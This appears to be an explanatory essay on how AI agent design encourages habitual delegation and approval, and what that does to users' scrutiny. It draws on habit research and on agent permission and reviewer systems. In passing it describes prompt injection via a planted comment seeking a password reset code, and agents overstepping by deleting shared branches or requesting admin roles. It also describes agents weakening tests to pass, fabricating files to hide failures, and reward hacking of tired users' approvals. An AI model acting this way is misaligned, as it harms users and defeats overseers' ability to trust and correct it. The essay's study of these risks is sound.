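# Designing AI agents for habitual delegation, and what it does to user scrutiny

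## Background: AI agents and the user's part in overseeing them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things, to reach a goal a user has set. While a chatbot can tell someone when the trains run, an agent can also buy the ticket. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to pick each action, and ordinary software to carry it out.

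Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to act on it. It becomes habitual when a user has delegated the same sort of task so many times that the familiar situation can prompt them to do so again with little or no fresh decision. Companies that make agents want users to delegate habitually and often. Yet many safeguards still depend on user scrutiny, which means paying enough attention to what the agent proposes or has done to notice a fault. People who build and study agents disagree about whether designing for habitual delegation weakens that scrutiny.

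### Two agents at work

A typical user has connected an agent to her email and to the shops she uses, and it answers routine messages and orders what she needs. When a colleague is leaving, she asks the agent to read the email thread about the present, buy the gift the group agreed on, and write to everyone with their share of the cost. The agent works in a loop. The model reads her request and picks an action, such as searching her inbox. The software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the task is done.

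Products are already close to this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent, ChatGPT Work, that can act across a user's apps and files and spend hours on a project. Its remote browser could not sign in to websites or make payments at first, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August 2026, the technology site Notebookcheck was describing a version that could sign in and asked the user to confirm each booking and payment.

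In the coding case, a developer has to find out why a test is failing. A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code behaves as it should. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, use this job to show how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, used to work. Kiro stopped for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before rerunning the tests to see whether the edit had helped.

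Either agent can go wrong in more than one way. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes gives four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would have approved. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is private. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic did not see this in practice at the time.

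Hughes's examples come from the company's own incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent found branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. Similar things could go wrong with the leaving present. The agent might buy a gift the group had rejected, or send the cost breakdown to the colleague who is leaving. A stranger's email might contain a planted instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product OpenAI has since retired, describes a similar attack, in which an agent looking for a restaurant comes across a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site.

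### Where a user can step in

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, cites earlier interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, should be counted separately, as a fifth point at which a user can scrutinize the agent.

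The user's part in oversight starts with the wording of the task. OpenAI warned users of its earlier agent against requests like "Check my email and handle everything", which leave the agent to decide what "everything" covers. A user who wants an agent to buy a gift can leave much less room for error by naming the gift and setting a price limit. A developer can tell the agent to fix a test but not to push the change to the shared copy of the project. Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a limit stated in conversation can disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space. A formal rule that denies the action does not have this weakness.

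Next, the user may get to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores, and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the code until the developer accepts. The developer can rewrite the plan first. When she accepts it, she also chooses from the same menu whether to approve each edit by hand or let the agent work without routine prompts. A plan for the present might name the shop, the item, the price and the people who will get the email. The user can check it in one reading, but the agent may later run into something the plan did not cover.

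Approval prompts come later, when the action is specific. OpenAI advises users of its remote browser to check the website, recipient, item, date, any price, and the action itself before they confirm. Most adults can do that for a purchase. But a coding agent's prompt may show a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), which takes skill to read. A command that is harmless in general can also be wrong for a particular task, so developers need to remember what they delegated. Salerno and colleagues point out that developers have to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task.

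The user can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. OpenAI's earlier agent let the user take over the browser, and it had a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. For its current agent, OpenAI tells users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong website or works with the wrong information. Users can do this only if they are present, but browser tasks continue in the background after they leave the conversation, pausing only if the agent needs information or a confirmation.

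The last step is reviewing the result, which is a strong safeguard only when the work can be undone. The developer can open a diff, a line-by-line view of what the agent changed, and undo any of it. She might notice that the agent got the test to pass by weakening it. The woman with the present can look at the order and the sent email, but she can't unsend the email. She also has to check that the order went through. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* cautions that neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT establishes that a transaction was completed.

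An agent's developer decides how many of these points a user gets, which is the central claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback on plans and results but cannot take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop. A developer can still build a very capable agent to pause at every step. The essay leaves open how to keep approvers engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping".

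### Permission settings

A permission setting determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Four types are common, and most products offer several of them.

Under the strictest permission setting, the agent asks every time. In ChatGPT, this setting is called "Always ask", and it covers both reading from a connected app and changing anything in it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Claude Code's Manual mode is a little looser and prompts before most edits, commands and network connections. Asking every time leaves every decision to the user, which is tedious. As approval prompts pile up, users pay less attention to them, which is usually called approval fatigue.

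A standing permission is an approval that covers future actions of the same kind. ChatGPT's approval card can offer "Always allow" next to "Allow once", and coding agents let developers save rules that permit a given command. The user approves a whole class of actions at once, before seeing most of them, so the breadth of the class matters a great deal. A rule that lets the agent run any Python script is much broader than one that lets it run a single project's tests, because a script can do nearly anything.

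Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking. It can be partial, as in a Claude Code mode that lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely but still asks before running riskier commands, or close to total, as with Kiro's "trust-all-tools". A broad standing permission has much the same effect. Choosing "Always allow" for an email account, for example, auto-approves most of what the agent does in that account. The user is left with wording the task beforehand, reviewing the work afterward, and watching as much as she chooses in between.

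In the newest arrangement, a model takes the user's place in reviewing an agent's actions and decides whether they may go ahead. Claude Code first checks actions against the user's own rules, and automatically allows most reading and most edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user. Kiro's reviewer classifies actions as safe or unsafe, and refers those it cannot classify to the user.

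The user's instructions now serve as the record of what she authorised, so vague wording is riskier. She gets fewer prompts, but if the reviewer works well, those she does get are harder to decide. She is still responsible for reviewing the work at the end, and Anthropic tells users not to treat the mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

| Setting | The leaving present | The failing test | What the user still does |
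|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A card appears before the agent reads the thread, buys the gift or sends the email | A prompt appears before each test run and each edit | Judges each action |
| Standing permission | After one "always allow" for the email account, messages go out without a card | Test runs go ahead under a saved rule; edits still prompt | Judges a class of actions once, and has to remember the rule |
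| Auto-approve | Purchase and email both go through unasked, if the product permits it | Edits and commands run at once | Words the task, watches if she wishes, reviews |
| Automated reviewer | A model clears the email and may refer the purchase to her | A model checks the commands and blocks or clears them | Words the task with care, answers the leftover prompts, reviews |

Real products mix these approaches. ChatGPT has a setting that approves low-risk actions automatically, but riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer whose workings they could see little of and could not control. Products also differ in their default setting for new users.

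A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach once they run, which these permission settings do not do. The operating system enforces the sandbox, for instance by cutting off network access. A developer can combine a tight sandbox with loose permissions, or the reverse.

### Scrutiny and the terms around it

Oversight is the ability to notice, stop, correct or reverse what an agent does, and scrutiny is the part of oversight that depends on the user's attention. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five means of oversight while an agent runs: a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, a way to interrupt or take over, an explanation of each action, and a preference for reversible actions. The distinction between oversight and scrutiny matters because a confirmation step protects users only if they read it, whereas an agent that saves an email as a draft instead of sending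 it protects even a user who isn't paying attention.

Four other ideas tend to run together in arguments about agents:

- A habit is a learned link between a situation and a response, which sets off the response without deliberation. Opening the inbox in the morning and handing it straight to the agent could become one.
- Habituation is the weakening of attention to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It concerns what the user notices, so a person can stop seeing approval cards without having any habit of delegating.
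- Trust is an expectation that the agent will do the job properly. It may rest on a good record or on very little, and a bad mistake can end it.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can show itself the first time someone uses a system, before any habit has had time to form.

All four can lead a user to click "Allow", but they call for different remedies. A redesigned prompt might help with habituation but do nothing about misplaced trust, and if a user's trust is well founded, there may be little to remedy.

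### Less attention, and safeguards that need it

Companies sell agents on the promise that users won't have to watch them. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) advertises team agents that "keep working even when you're not". Giri and Raina close their announcement by inviting developers to enjoy "building with minimal interruptions". This appeals to users because an agent that needed watching throughout would save them little time.

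The safeguards often depend on the user's attention, even when the agent is promoted as working without it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it promoted scheduled tasks that run while the user is away from her computer and phone. In the same announcement, it assured her that she could follow the agent's progress, change its direction and approve important actions. For the earlier agent, OpenAI listed confirmations and watch mode among its protections, but acknowledged that they did not remove all risk and told users that it "remains important to monitor" the agent.

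These promises can be compatible. The woman with the leaving present could let the agent search her inbox without checking it and save her attention for the purchase. She would then pay less attention overall but still enough to the step that matters. However, the ease of handing over the task may carry over to the approval card, so that she confirms the wrong gift as readily as the right one. It is unclear whether designing for habitual delegation has that effect, or whether users who check less are mostly responding sensibly to agents that have proved reliable. The answer affects how much a safety arrangement can rely on her response to the card.

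## How delegating to an agent becomes a habit

Suppose the woman who had an agent organise the leaving present starts giving it her inbox too. On the first morning she thinks about which messages are sensitive, words the request carefully and reads the replies. It saves her half an hour, so she does the same the next day. A few months later she sits down with her coffee, sees the unread messages and hands them over without first considering whether an agent should handle them.

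### From a decision to a cue

In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, the psychologists Wood and Neal (2007) describe how this kind of change happens. It starts with a cue, a feature of the situation that is present each time the person acts, such as a place, another person, or whatever she did just before. For the inbox, the cue might be the coffee or the sight of the unread messages.

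She then has to respond to the cue in the same way many times, and early on she does so because doing so is rewarding. Wood and Neal give the example of someone who buys a newspaper with their morning coffee. At first they want something to read. With each purchase, that goal matters less, until seeing the barista or ordering is enough to trigger the purchase. Each repetition slightly strengthens a link in memory between the situation and the response.

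The reward's exact role is unsettled. The link between the situation and the action may be enough by itself, or the situation may become motivating because the reward so often followed it, as a cinema can make people want popcorn. Wood and Neal think both explanations may be right.

Once a habit forms, the cue triggers the response without the goal, so the habit can outlast a change of mind. The links between cue and response build up slowly, and they barely change when a person briefly wants something different or acts differently once or twice. A user who hands her inbox to an agent every morning may read about an agent that forwarded confidential emails, sincerely decide to be more careful, and still hand over the inbox the next day. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, a later review, concludes that changing people's intentions does little to habit memory, and that changing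 the rewards or disrupting the cues works better.

Some of the evidence that cues trigger habits comes from students who moved to a new university. Wood and Neal report that everyday habits, such as reading the newspaper, broke down when the move changed the students' usual setting for them. Changes in what the students wanted did not explain the breakdown. Similarly, a new job or a redesigned app might make an agent's user think again, for a while, about whether to delegate.

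People can still pursue goals when they act out of habit, though. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing when they meant to do something else. They found that habitual responses come to mind whatever the person's goals are, but that people can also use those responses to pursue a goal. The woman can hand over her inbox out of habit and still want the replies to be good.

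Wood and Neal also distinguish habit from a more flexible kind of automatic behaviour, which still depends on the person's goal even though they give it little thought. If the woman pauses before delegating on an unusual day, such as when the inbox holds a letter about her own redundancy, her behaviour is of this more flexible kind. A lot of routine delegation may be like that, and it's much less worrying than habit in the strict sense.

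### How long it takes

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, as each tried to form a new habit. The volunteers chose a healthy behaviour they didn't already practise and tied it to a once-daily event, for example by drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running for fifteen minutes before dinner. For 84 days they reported on a website whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42.

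Lally and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here x is the day, y is the automaticity score, a is the score's plateau, b is the total rise, and c sets how fast the score rises. The early repetitions raise the score the most. With the median values in the study (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), the score rises by about 7.6 points in the first week and by about 0.6 in the week after day 60.

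A curve of this shape never quite reaches its plateau, so the researchers calculated how long each person needed to get 95% of the way there. The median was 66 days. The middle half of the participants took between 39 and 102 days, and the full range was 18 to 254. Missing a single day made almost no difference. The median was 91 days for exercise and 59 for drinking, but the groups were too small to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

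The 66-day figure has since become a popular rule, but it deserves some caution. It describes only the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. Many of the others had been less consistent. The study stopped after 84 days, so at least a quarter of the times are extrapolations. Participants also rated their own automaticity, which may be hard for people to notice in themselves.

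A newer meta-analysis, *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), doesn't make the figure much more certain. It covers 20 studies of health behaviours such as flossing, diet and exercise, with 2,601 participants in total. Habit scores were about 0.69 standard deviations higher after the interventions than before, so people do form habits when they try. But only four studies reported how long it took. One was Lally's, and another found a median of 59 days for healthy eating, although just 23% of its participants reached the threshold. In a study of daily stretching, habits took an average of 106 days to form for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Individual times across the studies ranged from 4 to 335 days. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias.

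Two months is therefore a fair guess for how long a simple behaviour with one cue a day takes to become a habit, though it is unreliable for any particular person. Delegating to an agent may differ because some users meet the cue far more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code is used for an average of 20 hours a week. A typical session has about four exchanges, and the agent takes around ten actions per prompt. If the number of repetitions matters more than the number of days, a developer could form a habit within a few weeks. Lally and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two because they lacked complete records of how often people performed the behaviour.

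Heavy use doesn't prove habit, however. In Anthropic's data, which cover about 400,000 sessions, people still made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, though only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts' prompts each led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. A model rated expertise and judged who made each decision by reading transcripts, and nobody measured how automatic the delegating was. Still, if heavy delegation came mainly from thoughtlessness, one wouldn't expect experts to delegate more than novices.

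### What people with strong habits look up

A habit of delegating could reduce scrutiny by leading people to gather less information before they delegate. The closest evidence comes from research on travel. *Habit, information acquisition, and the process of making travel mode choices* (Verplanken, Aarts and Van Knippenberg, 1997) reports three studies of how people choose a means of transport. Participants with a strong habit of using one means of transport looked up less information before choosing than participants with a weak habit, and they chose in a less elaborate way. A companion study, *Habit and information use in travel mode choices* (1997), statistically analysed each participant's judgments to see how they used the information they were given. People with stronger habits again used it in a less elaborate way.

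Verplanken and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the effect. They first made participants accountable for their choices. Everyone looked up more information, but the researchers found no sign that accountability narrowed the gap between people with strong and weak habits. They then got participants to pay closer attention to the choice. This worked at first, but the gap came back over a series of choices.

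Someone who hands their inbox to an agent every morning may spend less time considering whether that day's messages suit an agent and what limits to set. A reminder to consider these questions might help for a week and then stop helping. Holding people accountable for what they delegate might make everyone somewhat more careful, including habitual users.

The studies show little beyond this, because they compared people who already had strong or weak habits, and those people may have differed in other ways. Someone who has driven the same route for years has less to look up and may choose just as well without doing so. The same could be true of someone who has seen an agent handle two hundred ordinary inboxes.

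The information the travellers skipped was also about which option to pick. In delegation, the equivalent is deciding whether to use the agent and how to word the task. Verplanken's travellers did nothing like reading an approval card ten minutes later. So the study gives some reason to worry about how carefully users oversee an agent when they delegate a task, but hardly any evidence about how carefully they approve its actions.

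### The product designer's version

Wood and Neal explain how habits form, whether or not anyone intends them to. *Hooked* (2014), by the product design writer Nir Eyal, is a handbook for forming them on purpose. It describes a four-phase loop that users repeat until the company no longer needs advertising to get their attention.

The first phase is a trigger. Early on it comes from outside, for example as a notification. Later it comes from inside, often as an unpleasant feeling such as boredom or the fear of missing something. The second phase is an action, which the designer makes as easy as possible. In the third, the user gets a variable reward, such as a social media feed that only sometimes has something good in it. Eyal thinks this unpredictability keeps people coming back. The last phase is investment, in which the user puts in something of their own, such as data, contacts or preferences.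 This improves the product for the next round and makes it harder to leave.

Trigger and action in Eyal's model correspond closely to cue and response in psychology. The emphasis on variable reward and investment is his own. He built the model from existing research and stories of successful companies, but those stories can't establish that the loop caused the success.

Variable reward also fits agents poorly. A user who delegates buying a gift wants it to arrive every time, so an agent that succeeded unpredictably would be a bad agent. The closest equivalent is an occasional pleasant find, such as a refund the user hadn't asked the agent to look for.

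Eyal is aware that the loop can do harm, but he argues that the same techniques can help people do things they already want to do, like exercising or staying in touch. He says designers should ask themselves whether they would use the product and whether they believe it materially improves its users' lives. He calls a designer who answers yes to both questions a facilitator, and one who answers no to both a dealer.

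Makers of agents do well on both of Eyal's tests. They use their own products: according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. And an agent that saves people several hours a week improves their lives. But the tests are about whether a product is good for its users overall, so an agent could pass both easily and still, as a side effect, get people used to approving things they haven't read. Eyal's defence is a decent answer to the charge that habit-forming products exploit people, but it doesn't address the worry about scrutiny.

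### Features that could build the habit

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that combine most of these features. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). The user can name it and talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Even the first users have had dots for little more than two months, so it's too early to know what habits they will form.

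**Proactive suggestions and notifications.** With a chatbot, the user has to think to ask. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, an account of his first days using a dot, identifies this as the difference between a dot and most AI, where the person starts the conversation and decides when to return to it. A dot looks for things to do in the meantime. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a drop in the price of a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. The dot has to send her such news in a message or notification, which supplies the outside trigger in Eyal's loop. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that a dot is limited to read-only tools for this unprompted background research, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI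 Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, finds the same limit in OpenAI's help pages.

ChatGPT Work already had scheduled tasks in July. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026), the release notes for its business customers, a task can run once, repeat on a schedule, start when something triggers it, or watch for changes. The woman could set the agent to sort her inbox at eight every morning and would not have to delegate the job again.

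Users can let ChatGPT continue its work with one press on an approval card. In the United States, this now extends to shopping. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that lets users complete a purchase inside ChatGPT by approving it. Approving takes very little effort, and the reward follows immediately.

The **"Always allow"** button grants a standing permission, so one press can replace many separate approvals. On some cards, OpenAI also lets the user approve the current action and turn on automatic approval of low-risk actions with a single press. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for any action that needs an additional safety review.

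**Memory and stored credentials.** OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* presents memory as a way to "spend less time repeating yourself". Memory can draw on past chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. Ortiz reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. In Eyal's terms, this stored information is investment, because it makes the agent more useful the longer someone has it, and a rival would have to start from nothing. It also makes each new task easier to hand over, and Singh and colleagues list low effort among the things that help a habit form.

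OpenAI is open about wanting its agents to act unasked. It advertises dots that "find ways to help before you ask", and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". Fidji Simo of OpenAI made a similar claim about Pulse, an earlier proactive feature of ChatGPT, writing in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that it helps people make progress even when they don't think to ask.

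OpenAI also wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, that it cares less about time spent than about whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. This is the nearest thing to a stated goal of daily use. But people can decide each day to come back, so it is an inference that OpenAI wants them to do so without deciding.

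The inference that designers intend the habit is even weaker for approvals. OpenAI tells users to check the app, the account and the action before they approve, and it doesn't offer "Always allow" for the actions it considers riskiest. A company that wanted people to click without reading would have little reason to do either. The easy approval buttons are more likely meant to reduce interruptions, which is the benefit Amazon's Kiro team advertises. Users can still form a habit that the designers didn't intend.

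### Handing over and approving are separate habits

These features could build two different habits. One is handing over tasks in response to a cue such as a full inbox. The other is pressing "Allow" when an approval card appears. Because a habit is tied to its cue, a user could form the first without the second. The woman might hand over her inbox every morning without thinking and still read each card before anything goes out. A colleague who uses an agent once a month, and thinks hard about whether to, might approve every card without reading it.

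Approving an agent's actions is a better candidate for a habit than handing over a task. Pressing "Allow" is the same small movement each time, whereas handing over a task usually means putting it into words, which change with the task. Lally and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple behaviours scored higher for habit than complex ones after the same number of repetitions. When users hand over a task, only the first step of opening the agent may become automatic, while they still think about what to ask for.

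The features listed above affect the two habits differently. The table lists predictions based on Wood and Neal's account. The habit studies behind these predictions did not involve agents.

| Feature | Habit of handing over | Habit of approving |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive suggestions | Less occasion for it, since the agent finds the task | A regular cue, with the work already prepared |
| Scheduled tasks | One decision replaces the daily repetition | Grows only if each run stops to ask |
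| One-click approval | Delegating becomes less of a chore | The response stays easy and identical |
| "Always allow" | Fewer interruptions, so delegating pays off sooner | The cue disappears for those actions |
| Memory and stored credentials | Requests get shorter | Fewer questions to answer |

Schedules and standing permissions don't depend on habit. A habit requires a person to keep repeating a response, but a user who sets up a recurring eight o'clock inbox run acts only once, and the software does the rest. If the run becomes a bad idea, it may continue just because she has forgotten that she set it up. To fix this, she only has to come across the setting again, since she has no urge to resist.

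A proactive agent may create a habit of approving work rather than delegating it. In an OpenAI example that Reynar repeats, one early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. He never delegated the task, so he had no chance to form a habit of delegating it. He only approved the result. If a dot brings its user several finished pieces of work a day, all in the same chat and nearly all of them fine, she has a stable cue, an easy response and a quick reward, which are close to ideal conditions for a habit of approving. She probably won't form any habit if it brings her only one a fortnight.

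Handing over tasks can still strengthen the habit of approving. A user who delegates more sees more approval cards, unless she has switched them off, so she gets more practice approving them. Wood and Neal also count the preceding action in a sequence among the cues that can trigger a habit. If a card always appears a few seconds after she hands over the inbox, delegating and approving could become one routine, just as buying a newspaper can become part of buying coffee. A card that appears an hour later, while she is doing something else, would not become part of that routine.

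## Four positions on habitual delegation

Delegating tasks to an agent can become a habit, and so can approving what it proposes. People who study, build and regulate agents disagree about how much harm either habit does. Hardly any of them think users read every approval prompt carefully, but they differ on whether this lack of care is a real loss and who should make up for it.

### Routine delegation wears down the overseer

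Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiments.

The idea goes back to industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983) described operators of automated plants whose remaining jobs were to watch that the automatic system worked and to take over or call for help when it didn't. Taking over requires skill. In studies she cites, an experienced operator could move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills like this fade without use, and an operator who only watches isn't using them. *AI and the ironies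 of automation*, which applies her argument to language models, quotes her conclusion that an experienced operator who has been monitoring may become an inexperienced one.

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "irony of automation" to mean that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle. Bainbridge also warned, in a line quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones.

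A woman who hands her inbox to an agent every morning might, after six months without writing a routine reply, forget which client hates being chased and which of two colleagues called Sam works on the budget. If an approval card then shows a reply going to the wrong Sam, she could read it attentively and still miss the mistake, because she no longer knows enough to spot it.

Mitchell and colleagues think that using agents erodes people's attention as well as their skill. Attention can fade within an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on, and developers have complained of a similar decline in themselves. Skill would presumably take months to fade, and the evidence that AI has this effect is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research in which people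 who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but that doesn't establish that they would miss a mistake in somebody else's essay.

They also cite research on experienced developers, who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, since an agent can get a test to pass by weakening it. But people take shortcuts for many reasons, so the research doesn't show that these developers had lost any skill. A lack of skill is harder to rule out in newcomers, because someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the skill needed to check its work.

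Skill and attention also depend on different habits. The woman loses touch with her correspondence because she hands it over, and she would lose touch even if she read every card. Her attention to the cards fades because they keep coming.

#### The feedback loop

The most original part of the argument concerns training. Companies commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired user might approve a vague plan that she would have refused when alert, because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour smooth explanations, and the next version of the agent will produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Users then have even less reason to slow down, and their approvals become an even worse signal.

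This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct actions that someone has properly checked. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In this case, the model would score well because a tired human approved its actions without properly checking them.

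| Step in the loop | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Long use weakens checking | Good for attention within a session; suggestive for skill over months |
| Tired users approve plans they would otherwise question | Developers' accounts of themselves, and Anthropic's test with single commands |
| Developers count those approvals as success | Plausible, since they do track user behaviour; Mitchell and colleagues cite no company that trains an agent on approval clicks |
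| Training makes the agent's output easier to wave through | An analogy with flattering chatbots, which users prefer to less flattering ones |
| The new output weakens checking further | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call the loop "potential". They note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models, and take this as a reason to doubt that human feedback can keep correcting the systems. But this shift also counts against the loop, because approvals from tired users do less damage in training if human approvals matter less there. A company could break the loop by not training on approvals.

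They also raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what its user wouldn't inspect might hide its failures there. Researchers have observed agents hiding failures, for example by fabricating a file, but the idea that agents would choose where to hide them this way is also conjecture. If it is right, a predictable habit of approving is more dangerous than an occasional lapse.

#### Objections

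One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a long series of actions on the user's authority. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The objection still has some support, because experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which looks like adaptation.

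Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But an explanation can be wrong, and it helps only someone who reads it critically. No interface cures the fatigue of a long session either, so they want employers to protect people's attention and skills alongside changes to the product.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need much oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will produce such agents, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, including ones that make them less sceptical. This is a good reply to anyone who expects preference training alone to be enough, but it doesn't rule out other ways of making agents reliable. Users also have less need of a skill if they will very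 rarely use it.

### Approving every step was never good oversight

Anthropic and Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, agree that users stop reading approval prompts, and conclude that products should show far fewer of them. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which describes Cursor's automated reviewer, Gomes and McPeak say that asking for approval too often creates its own safety problem. Anthropic makes the same argument for its reviewer and warns that manual review "can become habitual". On this view, a prompt before every command was a poor safeguard even before users began approving out of habit.

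Most permission prompts concern something harmless and interrupt other work. Each one covers a single step, while the mistake may be in the overall plan. People seem to engage more with larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may think harder about plans, and plans may also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

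Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes plan approval as shifting users' oversight from each step to the overall strategy, where the company finds that users most want to exercise judgement. Users can still require their approval for particular actions, such as sending an invitation.

An automated reviewer then handles routine actions. Gomes and McPeak compare Cursor's reviewer to a dial because it is lenient when little is at stake and stricter as the consequences grow. It also considers context. For example, it can open a script to check whether it is safe to run, which a busy developer may not bother to do. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, as Claude Code's reviewer does. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

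Anthropic gives an example from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. A person clicking through prompts could easily have missed this because the command would have looked like part of the job.

The user's remaining job is to watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and notes that experienced users use auto-approve more but also interrupt more. The agent can help by asking questions when it is unsure, which Anthropic trains Claude to do. The company therefore opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily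 making anyone safer.

The case for fewer prompts depends on how easily users can step in. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review code before they release it. The woman with the leaving present can't do that with an email that has already been sent. So the case is strongest where mistakes are easy to find and undo, and much of the evidence for it comes from coding.

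Both companies also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because their agents are worth more to customers if they can work longer without stopping. Alongside its safety findings, Anthropic's announcement reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Gomes and McPeak open with productivity before discussing safety. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the companies gathered or paid for much of the evidence about their own products. Anthropic does limit the argument by advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

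### What matters is whether the design serves the user

Consumer regulators and digital rights campaigners care more about whether an agent's design serves the user's interests than about how often she checks it. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sees a lot of good in routine delegation. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) suggests that an agent could keep looking for better deals in the background, and that this might particularly help people who lack the time or confidence to compare tariffs and switch providers. They would lose much of that benefit if they had to check everything the agent did.

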